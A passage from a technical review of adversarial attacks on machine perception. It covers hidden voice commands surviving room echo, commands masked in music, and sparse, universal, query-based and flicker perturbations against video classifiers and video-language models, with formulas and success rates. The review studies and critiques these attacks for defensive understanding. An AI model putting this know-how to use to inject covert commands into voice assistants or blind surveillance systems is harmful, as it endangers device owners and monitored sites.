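$$x_h(n) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} h(m)\, x(n-m)$$

where n is the number of the sample and M is the length of the impulse response. This operation is a convolution, written $x * h$. Suppose h is (1, 0, 0.5), which means that the direct sound arrives at full strength and one echo follows two samples later at half strength. A recording with the samples 2, 4, 0, 0 then arrives as 2, 4, 1, 2. Real echoes last much longer. The reverberation time is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, and at 16,000 samples per second, a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds spans about 6,700 samples.

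The impulse response depends on the size of the room, its surfaces and contents, and the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *IMPERIO*, therefore consider the response practically impossible to predict exactly without access to the room. Background noise and the equipment also change the sound. For example, loudspeakers cannot reproduce very abrupt spikes, and Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, found that gradient descent often produces such spikes.

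### Training a perturbation on random rooms

An attacker who does not know the room can look for a perturbation that works in many rooms. The usual method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues developed for images. They used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle. For speech, the random transformation is the room:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim H}\left[\ell\big((x+\delta)*h,\; t\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

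H is a distribution of impulse responses, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and ℓ is the recogniser's loss on the target sentence t. The attacker cannot calculate the average over every room, so at each step they draw one or a few rooms at random, simulate playback there and adjust δ to reduce the loss. Over many steps, changes that help in only a few rooms tend to cancel out, leaving mainly those that help in most rooms.

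Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated rooms for training and another 100 for testing. They first looked for a small perturbation that worked in one random room, then raised the limit on its size by a fixed amount and required it to work in ten random rooms at once. They then added the masking loss from their earlier attack to hide the perturbation.

The masked attack and the 2018 attack never succeeded in the test rooms. Training the perturbation on random rooms raised the success rate to between 63 and 65 percent, depending on how much larger the perturbation could be. Lingvo transcribed only 31 percent of the unaltered clips perfectly in the same rooms, so echo disrupted the robust perturbations less often than it disrupted ordinary speech.

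Listeners noticed the difference, however. Qin and colleagues repeated their three listening tests with the robust clips:

| Clip | Exact target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners reported noise | Listeners identified the original | Listeners judged it different from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 6% | – | – |
| Robust | 63–65% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Robust and masked | 50% | 83% | 89% | 71% |

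Masking made the robust clips less conspicuous, and in direct comparisons listeners preferred the masked version 91 percent of the time. But they still reported noise in 83 percent of the masked clips. In the earlier study, where the attack did not have to work under room acoustics, listeners reported noise in 23 percent of the masked clips and 19 percent of the unaltered ones. Listeners reported less noise in the unaltered clips this time, and Qin and colleagues suggest this is because the altered clips were so obviously noisy. The two studies are therefore not directly comparable, but this effect is unlikely to explain the rise from 23 to 83 percent for masked clips.

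The 50 percent success rate applies only to the 81 percent of robust clips that Qin and colleagues could make less perceptible while keeping them robust. Their test rooms also came from the same simulator as the training rooms. They acknowledge that their clips do not yet fully work over the air, meaning when played through a real loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone.

### Whether masking survives the room

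Qin and colleagues computed the masking threshold from the original recording, not from the version that reaches a listener after the room has changed it. They argue that this makes little difference because the room changes the speech and the perturbation in the same way. A convolution in time corresponds to a multiplication at each frequency. In decibels, multiplication becomes addition, so the room adds some gain G(k) to both sounds at frequency k. If the masking threshold rises by the same amount, the gap between the perturbation and the threshold stays the same:

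$$\big(\bar p_\delta(k)+G(k)\big)-\big(\theta_x(k)+G(k)\big)=\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k)$$

Qin and colleagues' own formula multiplies the gap by the room's response. This fits levels expressed as power, but in decibels the gain cancels.

The argument assumes that most of the impulse response fits into one of the windows used to compute the spectrum, which lasts about an eighth of a second. This is reasonable for moderate echo. If sound fades at a steady rate, about 1.5 percent of the echo's energy arrives after the first eighth of a second when the reverberation time is 0.42 seconds, and about 17 percent when it is one second.

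Masking can fail in a room because speech at one frequency often masks noise at another, and the room can weaken the speech while amplifying the noise. In the earlier example, a tone of 80 dB at 1,000 hertz hid sounds of up to 59 dB one Bark higher, so a perturbation of 57 dB there would be inaudible. If the room weakens the tone by 4 dB and amplifies the perturbation by 4 dB, the threshold falls to about 54 dB and the perturbation rises to 61 dB, which is about 7 dB too loud. Masking is therefore most reliable when the speech and the perturbation are close in frequency. Participants in Qin and colleagues' study listened over headphones, so the study does not test how well masking works in a real room.

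The gains cancel only if both sounds come from the same loudspeaker. An attacker who wants to disrupt the transcription of a live conversation has to play the perturbation from somewhere else, so the two sounds have different impulse responses. If the gains are $G_1(k)$ for the speech and $G_2(k)$ for the perturbation, the perturbation's level relative to the masking threshold changes by $G_2(k) - G_1(k)$. A perturbation 5 dB below the threshold becomes audible at any frequency where its gain is more than 5 dB higher than the speech's. This difference also varies with the listener's position, so noise that the speech masks at the microphone may be audible to someone sitting nearer the loudspeaker. Listeners can also tell sounds apart by their direction.

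Timing is another problem. A perturbation that travels one metre further than the speech arrives about 3 milliseconds late, or nearly 50 samples. This delay has little effect on masking but can spoil a perturbation that has to line up with the speech. An error of a few tenths of a second could also move noise from a loud vowel into a pause. The attack on live speech by Xie and colleagues would face all these problems in a room.

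### Commands in music

Other researchers got attacks to work in real rooms by allowing much more noise. In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues hid voice commands in songs to attack the hybrid recogniser Kaldi. They changed each song until Kaldi's neural network detected the speech sounds of the command. To prepare the song for playback, they added random noise during this search to represent distortion from the equipment and surroundings, but they did not simulate echo.

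When Yuan and colleagues fed the songs to Kaldi as files, the signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB. The versions for playback had a ratio below 2 dB, so the perturbation had about 70 percent as much energy as the song. The team played these versions from three loudspeakers, recorded them with a phone 1.5 metres away, and passed the recordings to Kaldi. They report success rates of 60 to 96 percent, measured as the share of words that Kaldi transcribed correctly rather than the share of complete commands. One of their two commands was to call a nine-digit number, where a single wrong digit makes the attack fail.

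In an online survey, about 65 percent of listeners heard something abnormal in the playback versions. Most of those who reported noise attributed it to the loudspeaker or the radio, and only about 2 percent of all listeners thought it came from the song. No listener identified any word of the command.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech with two four-second music clips and three short target phrases, such as "open the door". They limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, which ordinary equipment reproduces well, and trained it with random noise and 615 impulse responses recorded in real environments. They played the clips half a metre from a microphone and also broadcast them by FM radio to a receiver in the same room.

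For every combination of clip and phrase, they found a version that worked in all ten plays, both from the loudspeaker and over the radio. They had played 500 intermediate versions of each attack ten times and selected the one with the least noise that always worked. The 100 percent success rate is therefore partly a result of this selection, and another room might give a lower rate. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 13.4 dB at best to 0.2 dB at worst, where the perturbation had almost as much energy as the music. Accepting a 50 percent success rate lowered the noise in every case.

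Without the recorded impulse responses, Yakura and Sakuma could still make DeepSpeech output "hello world", but the perturbation needed about two and a half times as much energy as the music. With the impulse responses, it needed about a ninth of the music's energy for the Bach clip and a fifteenth for the pop song.

Between 32 and 56 percent of listeners heard something abnormal in each of these clips. Some compared the sound to a bad phone connection or birds in the background. Even after Yakura and Sakuma told them that the clip contained a voice, nobody could make out the phrase. When listeners could choose from a list of eight phrases, at most two out of 25 chose correctly, which is no better than guessing. Yakura and Sakuma describe the attacks as almost unnoticeable, but listeners often noticed the noise, even though they couldn't recognize the words.

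### Full sentences in real rooms

*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) combined a masking loss with simulated impulse responses and reported attacks that worked through a loudspeaker in several environments and were "virtually imperceptible". According to Schönherr and colleagues, however, Szurley and Kolter evaluated these attacks only in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. If so, the results are little evidence of how well the attacks work in ordinary rooms.

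Schönherr and colleagues tested their attack in several ordinary rooms. They trained each perturbation on simulated box-shaped rooms of many sizes, with reverberation times of up to one second. They could also add the hearing thresholds from their 2018 attack. For each setting, they made 20 clips, played each one five times, and counted those that Kaldi transcribed exactly as the target.

Five of the 20 clips trained with simulated impulse responses of 512 samples worked in a laboratory with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds and the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. None of them worked when the reverberation time rose to 0.65 seconds, but two clips trained with impulse responses of 8,192 samples did. The longer impulse responses required more noise. Adding hearing thresholds to the clips trained with them raised the word error rate for the target sentence from 33 to 70 percent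 at the 0.42-second reverberation time, although two of the 20 clips still worked.

In three other rooms, one or two clips out of 20 worked when nothing stood between the loudspeaker and the microphone. None worked when Schönherr and colleagues put the loudspeaker under a table, but one worked in an office when they put it outside an open door. They conclude that a single clip can cover a wide range of rooms. The results show that this is possible, but most clips fail. Their attacker makes many clips in advance and keeps the most robust, so a low success rate matters less if the attacker can test the clips first.

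They also report that perturbations trained on generic rooms clearly outperformed those adapted to the target room. For speech, the average word error rate was 42 percent for the generic version and 65 percent for the adapted one. However, the number of clips that worked completely does not support this conclusion, because it was six of 60 for both versions across speech, music and birdsong.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried to optimise robustness and masking together rather than one after the other. Their loss combines the recogniser's error in random rooms with how far the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold. At each step, a neural network generates new impulse responses for these rooms. The search also adds noise and randomly shifts the start of the recording, because a recogniser cuts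 sound into short frames and the attacker cannot know where the frames will begin.

The attacks targeted a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, using 50 recordings and four target sentences. In simulated rooms, the combined attack had a word error rate of 26 percent for the target, better than the 37 percent for a robust attack without masking. The robust attack succeeded in 86 percent of the simulated tests for "Please open the door". When the clips were played in a small office, half a metre from the microphone, the word error rates rose to 97 and 95 percent, and neither attack produced a complete target sentence.

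Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out changes caused by the loudspeaker and the microphone. They also found that the attack worked better when the simulation matched the room more closely. When they trained only on reverberation times between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, a range that probably included the office's, the robust attack produced "Please open the door" in 8.4 percent of plays, and two of the 50 recordings worked every time. This improvement conflicts with Schönherr and colleagues' finding that adaptation raises the word error rate, but the two teams used different recognisers, equipment and rooms, so the question remains open.

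The 25 people in the listening study also heard more noise in the more robust clips. They rated 82 percent of the originals as clean, compared with 36 percent of the clips with masking alone and 6 percent of those from the combined attack. Nobody judged a clip from the combined attack identical to the original. The participants still transcribed the speech in every version correctly, so the noise was noticeable but did not change the correct transcription.

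### Commands that people hear but do not understand

An attacker who only needs to hide a command can let people hear the sound as long as they do not understand it. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini and colleagues created sounds that recognisers transcribed as commands but that people found hard or impossible to understand. Unlike ultrasonic commands, these sounds are audible. There is no original recording to preserve, so a perturbation limit does not apply.

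The researchers tested two versions of the attack. For the black-box version, they reduced a spoken command to the kind of features recognisers use and generated a new sound from those features. This removed details people rely on to understand speech. They played the new sounds to two phones about 3 metres away, with background noise, and paid online workers to transcribe the sounds.

| Command | Phone recognised the ordinary version | Phone recognised the distorted version | People understood the ordinary version | People understood the distorted version |
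|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Carlini and colleagues expected the distorted "Call 911" to be unintelligible, but people understood it better than the ordinary version. They point out that an attacker already knows the command, which makes it hard to judge whether other people will understand it. The same problem affects researchers who judge by ear whether their own perturbations are noticeable.

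The white-box version targeted Sphinx, an older open-source recogniser without a neural network. Carlini and colleagues greatly shortened each speech sound, which hindered people more than the recogniser. Sphinx recognised the command in 82 of 100 plays, while people understood only one of 377 distorted samples. In another test, they placed a distorted command between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24 percent of people tried to transcribe it, apparently because most did not take it for speech. They may still have noticed the noise, and someone who hears a strange sound just before a phone starts to respond may suspect a connection.

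*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) also aims to make commands hard to understand, using noise that interferes with human comprehension more than with automatic transcription. In *Disappeared Command*, Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) generated a noise-like command and then used a model of human hearing to search for music that would hide it. Most of their volunteers could not clearly make out the command in the music. The attack made no queries to the target, and its commands worked on commercial speech services in 82 percent of cases without music and 69 percent with it. Xu and colleagues report that the attack also works through household loudspeakers and phones, but less reliably after repeated playback and recording.

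### Access and proximity

Most of these attacks require full knowledge of the recogniser and a loudspeaker within a few metres of the microphone. The physical tests also involved different amounts of preparation:

| Attack | Knowledge of the recogniser | Distance from the microphone | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, phones | Queries only | About 3 m | Repeated trials to find a distortion that the recogniser accepts |
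| Carlini and colleagues, Sphinx | Full | 0.5 m | 32 hours, including playback and recording through the same loudspeaker |
| Yuan and colleagues | Full | 1.5 m | About two hours of computation per command |
| Yakura and Sakuma | Full | 0.5 m | More than 18 hours of playback in the room per attack |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Full | 1 to 6 m | Up to about 80 minutes of computation for ten seconds of audio with short impulse responses |
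| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Full | 0.5 to 3 m | An estimate of the room's reverberation time, for the only complete successes |

Distance can strictly limit attacks played through a loudspeaker. The phones that Carlini and colleagues tested did not recognise speech from more than 3.5 metres away, and the commands played to them were loud, at about 88 dB next to the phone. Ettenhofer and colleagues measured a word error rate that rose from 95 percent at half a metre to 99 percent at 3 metres.

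The attacker does not have to be in the room, because a video, a radio programme or a building's loudspeakers can play the sound. Yuan and colleagues uploaded a song containing the command "open the door" to YouTube and played it half a metre from a phone, where iFLYTEK's commercial speech recogniser transcribed the command correctly. The recogniser also transcribed it from a radio broadcast. A single broadcast could reach many devices, but the attacker could not do what Yakura and Sakuma did and test the sound in each room beforehand.

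Yuan and colleagues built the songs for Kaldi without access to iFLYTEK's model, so an attacker does not always need full knowledge of the target. But success depended on the command, since "good night" also worked every time, while "airplane mode on" never worked when they played it to the phone app. None of the songs they tried on DeepSpeech worked, even when they supplied the audio files directly.

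These physical tests date from 2016 to 2023, and the recognisers named in them do not include Whisper or systems built on large language models. The attacks on Whisper described above show that newer recognisers are vulnerable to altered files, but a success rate measured on files is poor evidence of how well an attack will work when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

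## Hiding a perturbation in video files and streams

An attacker who can edit a video file or intercept a camera's stream can set every pixel value directly, as with a photograph. The perturbation then reaches the classifier without the kind of distortion that a room's echo adds to sound. But unlike with a photograph, both the classifier and the viewer combine information from many frames.

### What time adds to an image attack

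Video classifiers combine frames in several ways. Some run an image network on each frame and average the results (pooling). Others feed the results into a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next. C3D and I3D, two convolutional networks that many attacks target, apply filters that span several frames. Averaging can dilute an error that affects only a few frames, while a recurrent network can carry it into its processing of frames that the attacker didn't change.

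Viewers are sensitive to changes between frames. Suppose an attacker brightens every pixel in a clip by 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The video becomes slightly lighter, and a viewer without the original has nothing to compare it with. If the attacker instead brightens the odd frames by 8 and darkens the even ones by 8, the perturbation has the same size in every $\ell_p$ norm, but the brightness now jumps by 16 from each frame to the next, so the video flickers. The norms don't capture the flicker because they don't measure how the perturbation changes between frames.

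### Altering only a few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, looked for perturbations that leave most frames unaltered. Their attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|\delta\|_{2,1} - L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y), \qquad \|\delta\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\delta_t\|_2$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation in frame t, T is the number of frames and λ sets how much the size of the perturbation counts. To calculate the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm, they take the straight-line length of the perturbation within each frame and add up the lengths.

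For example, an attacker could put the perturbation into one frame, with a length of 4, or spread it over four frames, with a length of 2 in each. Both perturbations have an $\ell_2$ norm of 4, since 4² = 4 × 2² = 16. The $\ell_{2,1}$ norm is 4 for the single frame but 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 for the four frames. An attacker who minimises the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm will therefore choose the single frame if both perturbations fool the classifier equally well.

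Minimising the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm can also remove a frame's perturbation $\delta_t$ completely. Shortening $\delta_t$ by one unit lowers the norm by one unit, however short $\delta_t$ already is, so a frame that contributes too little to the attack ends up unaltered. With the $\ell_2$ norm, the reduction becomes smaller as $\delta_t$ shrinks, so a faint perturbation usually remains.

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on UCF101, a collection of short YouTube clips showing 101 kinds of action. They had full knowledge of the classifier, which combined an image network with a recurrent one. The optimisation put most of the perturbation into the early frames and almost none into the last 20 of the 40 frames. They then allowed changes only in the first few frames:

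| Altered frames, out of 40 | Success rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The attack can succeed with fewer altered frames only by changing those frames more. By Wei and colleagues' measure, the perturbation is about 28 times larger with one altered frame than with 40.

The classifier also labels each frame, which shows how errors spread. In examples where only the first eight frames were altered, it also mislabeled the clean frames that followed. The effect fades, and in one of the four examples the last four frames had the correct labels again.

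To see whether the network's memory was responsible, Wei and colleagues compared classifiers while perturbing the first 20 frames, half of each clip. The attack succeeded on every clip with the LSTM and the GRU, two recurrent networks designed for long memory. It succeeded on 95.2 percent with a simpler recurrent network and on 87.3 percent with pooling. Perturbations built against the pooling classifier worked better on the LSTM, at 96.8 percent, than on the pooling classifier itself. This supports the explanation that memory spreads the error, but the high success rate against pooling shows that a classifier without recurrent memory is also vulnerable.

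An altered frame between clean ones differs from its neighbours and may appear as a brief flash. This casts doubt on Wei and colleagues' expectation that sparse perturbations would be harder to notice. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) considered sparsity undesirable because of this effect and spread a smooth change over all the frames.

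Sparse attacks make it easier to keep the correct answer unchanged. If an attacker replaced one of 40 frames with an unrelated picture, people would usually still recognise the action. The perturbation in that frame therefore needs to be small only if the attack has to go unnoticed or be comparable with other attacks.

### Live streams with unknown clip boundaries

Wei and colleagues' attacker knows where the clip begins. But a surveillance system cuts a continuous stream into often overlapping clips, and an attacker can't tell where each one starts. Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019) designed an attack for this situation in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*. Their attacker knows the classifier and either intercepts the stream or has installed malware that alters it.

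The attacker also does not know when the activity they want to hide will occur, and has no time to compute a new perturbation for each clip. Li and colleagues therefore used a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to the stream continuously. They considered whether the attacker could replay old footage instead, but argued that the people, their actions and the weather would have to match on every camera. This is a good argument against replay in a long attack, but old footage might be enough for a short break-in in front of a single camera.

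A universal perturbation that runs all the time can expose the attack by making the classifier mislabel other activities, which an operator could notice even if the picture looked normal. In one experiment, the target classifier was C3D, which takes 16-frame clips, and the activity to hide was "apply lipstick" from UCF101. An ordinary universal perturbation hid that activity in 84 percent of clips, but the classifier then labelled only 45.2 percent of all other clips correctly. For example, it mistook crawling babies for people cutting food in a kitchen.

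Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to generate a perturbation with two goals. If $Q_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y, the training minimises

$$\sum_{o=0}^{15}\left[\lambda \sum_{x \in \text{target}} -\log\left(1-Q_y(x+\delta^{(o)})\right) + \sum_{x \in \text{other}} -\log Q_y(x+\delta^{(o)})\right]$$

The sum over target clips falls when the classifier assigns a low probability to the hidden activity's correct label, and the sum over other clips falls when those clips keep their correct labels. A smaller λ puts more weight on leaving other activities unaffected.

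The index o is needed because the attacker doesn't know where each clip begins. The attacker repeats the same 16 frames of perturbation throughout the stream, so a clip that starts eight frames late receives frames 9 to 16 followed by frames 1 to 8. The term $\delta^{(o)}$ is the perturbation rotated by o frames. Training on all 16 rotations produces what Li and colleagues call a circular perturbation, which should work wherever the clip begins.

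| Perturbation | Clip boundaries | "Apply lipstick" clips misclassified | Other clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary universal | Known | 84.0% | 45.2% |
| Two goals, not circular | Known | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Two goals, not circular | Unknown | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| Two goals, circular | Unknown | 84.0% | 87.5% |

The circular perturbation lowered accuracy on other activities by only about four percentage points, so the output as a whole would look almost normal. A limit on pixel values could not ensure this, because it constrains the picture rather than the labels. Individual labels could still look odd. In one case, the classifier changed "apply lipstick" to "apply eye makeup", which an operator might accept, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone would notice a baseball hit labelled as applying makeup. They also suggest that defenders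 could look for sudden changes in the labels of consecutive clips.

A single pattern repeated on every frame worked about as well on UCF101, with both rates above 83 percent, apparently because C3D can recognise many of these activities from their appearance alone. On Jester, a hand-gesture dataset where movement matters more, the repeated pattern hid "sliding hand right" in 84.6 percent of clips, about as often as the circular perturbation. It hid "shaking hand", which does not resemble any other gesture in the dataset, in 70.9 percent of clips, compared with 79 percent for the circular perturbation. The repeated pattern also left only 54.8 percent of the other gestures correctly classified.

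Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 out of 255 per pixel value and called the result "quasi-imperceptible". They took this limit from work on still images. A repeated pattern does not flicker, but it stays in place while the scene moves behind it, so it could be visible in a way that a test on photographs would not reveal.

### Attacking through queries

Both attacks require access to the classifier's parameters. Without that access, an attacker has to estimate the gradient from the classifier's scores, which takes many queries because a clip has so many pixels. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of queries with V-BAD, which they described as the first black-box attack framework for video.

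V-BAD starts with ordinary image classifiers that the attacker can download. These provide a rough perturbation for each frame, which V-BAD divides into 64 patches. The attacker estimates one weight for each patch, or 2,048 weights for a clip of 32 frames, instead of the best change for every pixel. To do this, they vary all the weights at random, query the target classifier 48 times and give more influence to the variations that helped the attack. They then adjust the perturbation by one step of projected gradient descent and repeat.

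The attacker sees only the most probable label and its probability. This is enough for an untargeted attack, which starts from the original video and tries to lower that probability. If a targeted attack started there, the output would not at first include the chosen wrong label. V-BAD therefore starts from a video that the classifier already gives this label, and gradually moves it towards the original without losing the label. It stops when no pixel value differs from the original by more than 5 percent of the full range.

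Jiang and colleagues tested I3D and a recurrent classifier, with a maximum of 300,000 queries per video. The figures below are the average number of queries per successful attack, with success rates in brackets.

| Videos | I3D, untargeted | Recurrent, untargeted | I3D, targeted | Recurrent, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 3,642 (100%) | 784 (100%) | 60,687 (98%) | 84,294 (93.1%) |
| HMDB-51 | 1,152 (100%) | 197 (100%) | 34,260 (96.8%) | 44,944 (98%) |
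| Kinetics-400 | 1,012 (100%) | 293 (100%) | 54,528 (100%) | 70,897 (97%) |

For targeted attacks, this is similar to what black-box attacks on photographs needed at the time, even though a video can have a hundred times as many pixel values. Over many steps, a rough gradient estimate was enough, even with an average cosine similarity to the true gradient of less than 0.005, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

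An untargeted attack with a few hundred queries seems practical against a service that returns scores. But a targeted attack on I3D with a UCF101 video would take about 17 hours at one query per second and would send the service tens of thousands of nearly identical clips. Those queries could expose the attacker even if the final perturbation is well hidden.

### Transformers and video-language models

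Transformers have since replaced many of these classifiers. They divide a clip into small pieces and learn which pieces to relate to each other across space and time. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 older and newer classifiers on 100 videos from Kinetics-400, which covers 400 kinds of action. Its white-box attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

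The newer models were more accurate on clean videos but not clearly more robust. The attacks' average success rate was between 62 and 69 percent for four transformers (VideoMAE, VideoMAEv2, TimeSformer and Video Swin). For convolutional networks, it ranged from 55 percent for TSM to 77 percent for R(2+1)D. VideoMAEv2 classified 84 percent of videos correctly when they were clean and 29 percent under attack.

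The averages combine attacks of very different strengths. Across all models, a basic iterative gradient attack succeeded 93 percent of the time and reduced accuracy to 5 percent, while an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. A model's average is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would withstand the strongest attack.

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that how a model combines evidence over frames matters more than whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network. The most robust model in their comparison, TAdaFormer, adapts its processing over time, and attacks on it succeeded 49.5 percent of the time. The conclusion is plausible, and Wei and colleagues also found differences between ways of combining frames. But the models in the benchmark also differ in size and training, and with 100 videos a difference of a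 few percentage points could be due to chance.

Developers often build video systems on a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained and published. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, used this to attack such systems without any queries and without knowing their task. The attacker takes the published model f, which turns each frame into a list of features, and looks for a small perturbation that changes the features as much as possible:

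$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_1$$

If the victim's system still relies on similar features, it is likely to make errors too. Further training by the victim changes the features and makes the attack less reliable. Lu and colleagues therefore added a term that compares clean and altered features across frames, to avoid fitting the perturbation too closely to the published model. Another term disrupts how consistently the features develop from frame to frame. They report that the attack was effective on 24 video tasks, including finding when an action occurs and answering questions about a clip. The attacker must know or guess which published model the victim used.

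Systems that answer questions about video combine a video encoder with a large language model, and can fail in more ways than a classifier. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) describes a network that generates perturbations for such systems. Its perturbations lowered the systems' scores on average 22.8 percent more than the next best attack. In one example, a system mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat. It also gave wrong answers about things it had apparently recognised correctly. It still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, because it could answer that question from stored knowledge.

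*VidDoS* (2026) reports that faint noise spread over whole frames is a poor way to stop video-language models from serving their users. These models usually process only some of the frames and then condense the result, which dilutes the noise before it reaches the language model. To avoid this dilution, the attack replaces a small area of the picture with a concentrated patch, which is generally easier to see. *CAVALRY-V* and the attack by Lu and colleagues show that less conspicuous perturbations can still cause wrong answers, so dilution does not protect these models in general.

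### Norms instead of viewers

Evidence that people overlook these perturbations is weaker for video than for speech, where several teams ran listening tests. Wei et al. and Li et al. judged example frames themselves and reported no tests with viewers. Jiang et al. and Lu et al. defined a small change by its $\ell_\infty$ norm.

Plinskiy and colleagues calculated several measures of visual quality. One of them, VMAF, has a maximum of about 100, and the attacked videos averaged between 91 and 98 depending on the model, which suggests that they still looked good overall. But several of the other measures compare one frame at a time and can miss flicker, and a high average can hide a brief disturbance.

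A useful test would play altered clips to people without showing them the originals and ask whether anything looked wrong. The result would also depend on how they watch. Li and colleagues point out that security staff may have to monitor many cameras at once, which is exhausting and makes it easy to miss things. A content moderator who can pause a suspicious clip and step through it has a much better chance of finding a single altered frame.

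## Attacks on filmed scenes: flickering light and printed patterns

An attacker who cannot edit a video file or intercept a stream may still change what the camera films, for example by altering the lighting or wearing a shirt with a printed pattern. Neither method lets the attacker control individual pixels, and the change has to keep working while people move and the light varies. Most attacks that manage this are visible, so it matters a great deal whether the people who see them find them suspicious.

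### One colour offset per frame

Pony and colleagues built a perturbation that a lamp could reproduce. For each frame, they chose three numbers, one to add to the red value of every pixel, one to the green and one to the blue, so a clip of T frames has only 3T numbers to optimise. That is 270 numbers for the classifier I3D, which takes 90 frames. If an attacker could change every pixel separately, a clip at 224 by 224 pixels would have about 13.5 million.

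Each altered frame has a slight tint but no added texture. Naeh, Pony and Mannor (2020) argue in *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks*, the first version of the paper, that detectors that look for adversarial patterns in single images will therefore miss the tint. Ordinary videos also contain small shifts in colour and brightness, caused by changing light or the camera's automatic adjustments.

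They measured the perturbation in two ways:

$$\text{thickness}(\delta) = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{c}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\delta_t^c|, \qquad \text{roughness}(\delta) = \frac{1}{3(T-1)}\sum_{c}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|\delta_t^c-\delta_{t-1}^c|$$

Here $\delta_t^c$ is the offset of colour channel c in frame t. Thickness is the average size of the offset, and roughness is the average change from one frame to the next. Both are percentages of the full range of pixel values. In the published version, roughness also includes the step from the last frame back to the first, which suits a looping pattern.

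A constant offset of 5 percent has a thickness of 5 and a roughness of 0, and a viewer sees a slightly lighter video. An offset that alternates between +2 and −2 percent has a thickness of only 2, but it changes by 4 points from one frame to the next, so its roughness is 4 and the viewer sees flicker.

The attack minimises the classifier's loss plus two visibility penalties. The first, $D_1$, is the mean squared offset. The second, $D_2$, adds the squared change between consecutive frames to the square of $\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}$, which measures how abruptly the trend changes. This expression is 0 for a steady fade through offsets of 1, 2 and 3, but −6 (36 when squared) for a spike of 0, 3 and 0. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the balance between keeping the change small and keeping it smooth.

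Naeh and colleagues also designed the loss so that the attack would not make the wrong label more probable than necessary:

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; \min\left(\frac{\ell_m^2}{m},\; \ell_m\right)\right), \qquad \ell_m = p_y - \max_{i\neq y} p_i + m$$

In this formula, $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and m is a margin of 0.05. If the correct label has a probability of 0.60 and the most probable wrong label has 0.20, the loss is 0.45. If the wrong label leads 0.43 to 0.40, the loss is 0.008, and it reaches zero once the lead is 0.05. From then on, the optimisation only reduces the penalties. In one run, the wrong label took the lead after 40 steps, and thickness and roughness began to fall shortly afterwards.

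On one video, penalising only thickness gave a perturbation with 0.87 percent thickness and 1.24 percent roughness. Penalising only roughness gave 1.66 percent thickness and 0.6 percent roughness, so halving the flicker roughly doubled the size of the change. In a clip of someone juggling, Pony and colleagues judged a larger but smoother change less noticeable than a smaller, rougher one. Their judgement fits the idea that viewers are more sensitive to flicker than to a slow drift in colour, but it is their own impression of a single clip.

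### One video, any video, any starting point

Pony and colleagues attacked clips from Kinetics-400 that I3D otherwise classified correctly, with full knowledge of the model.

| Perturbation | Timing relative to the clip | Success rate | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for one video | Synchronised | 100% | About 1% |
| Universal | Synchronised | 93% | 15.5% |
| Universal | Not synchronised | 83% | 18% |

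A thickness of 1 percent is an average change of about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Naeh and colleagues report that such a perturbation raised a video's overall roughness by only 0.4 percentage points on average, because the brightness already varied from frame to frame. The perturbation made some videos smoother.

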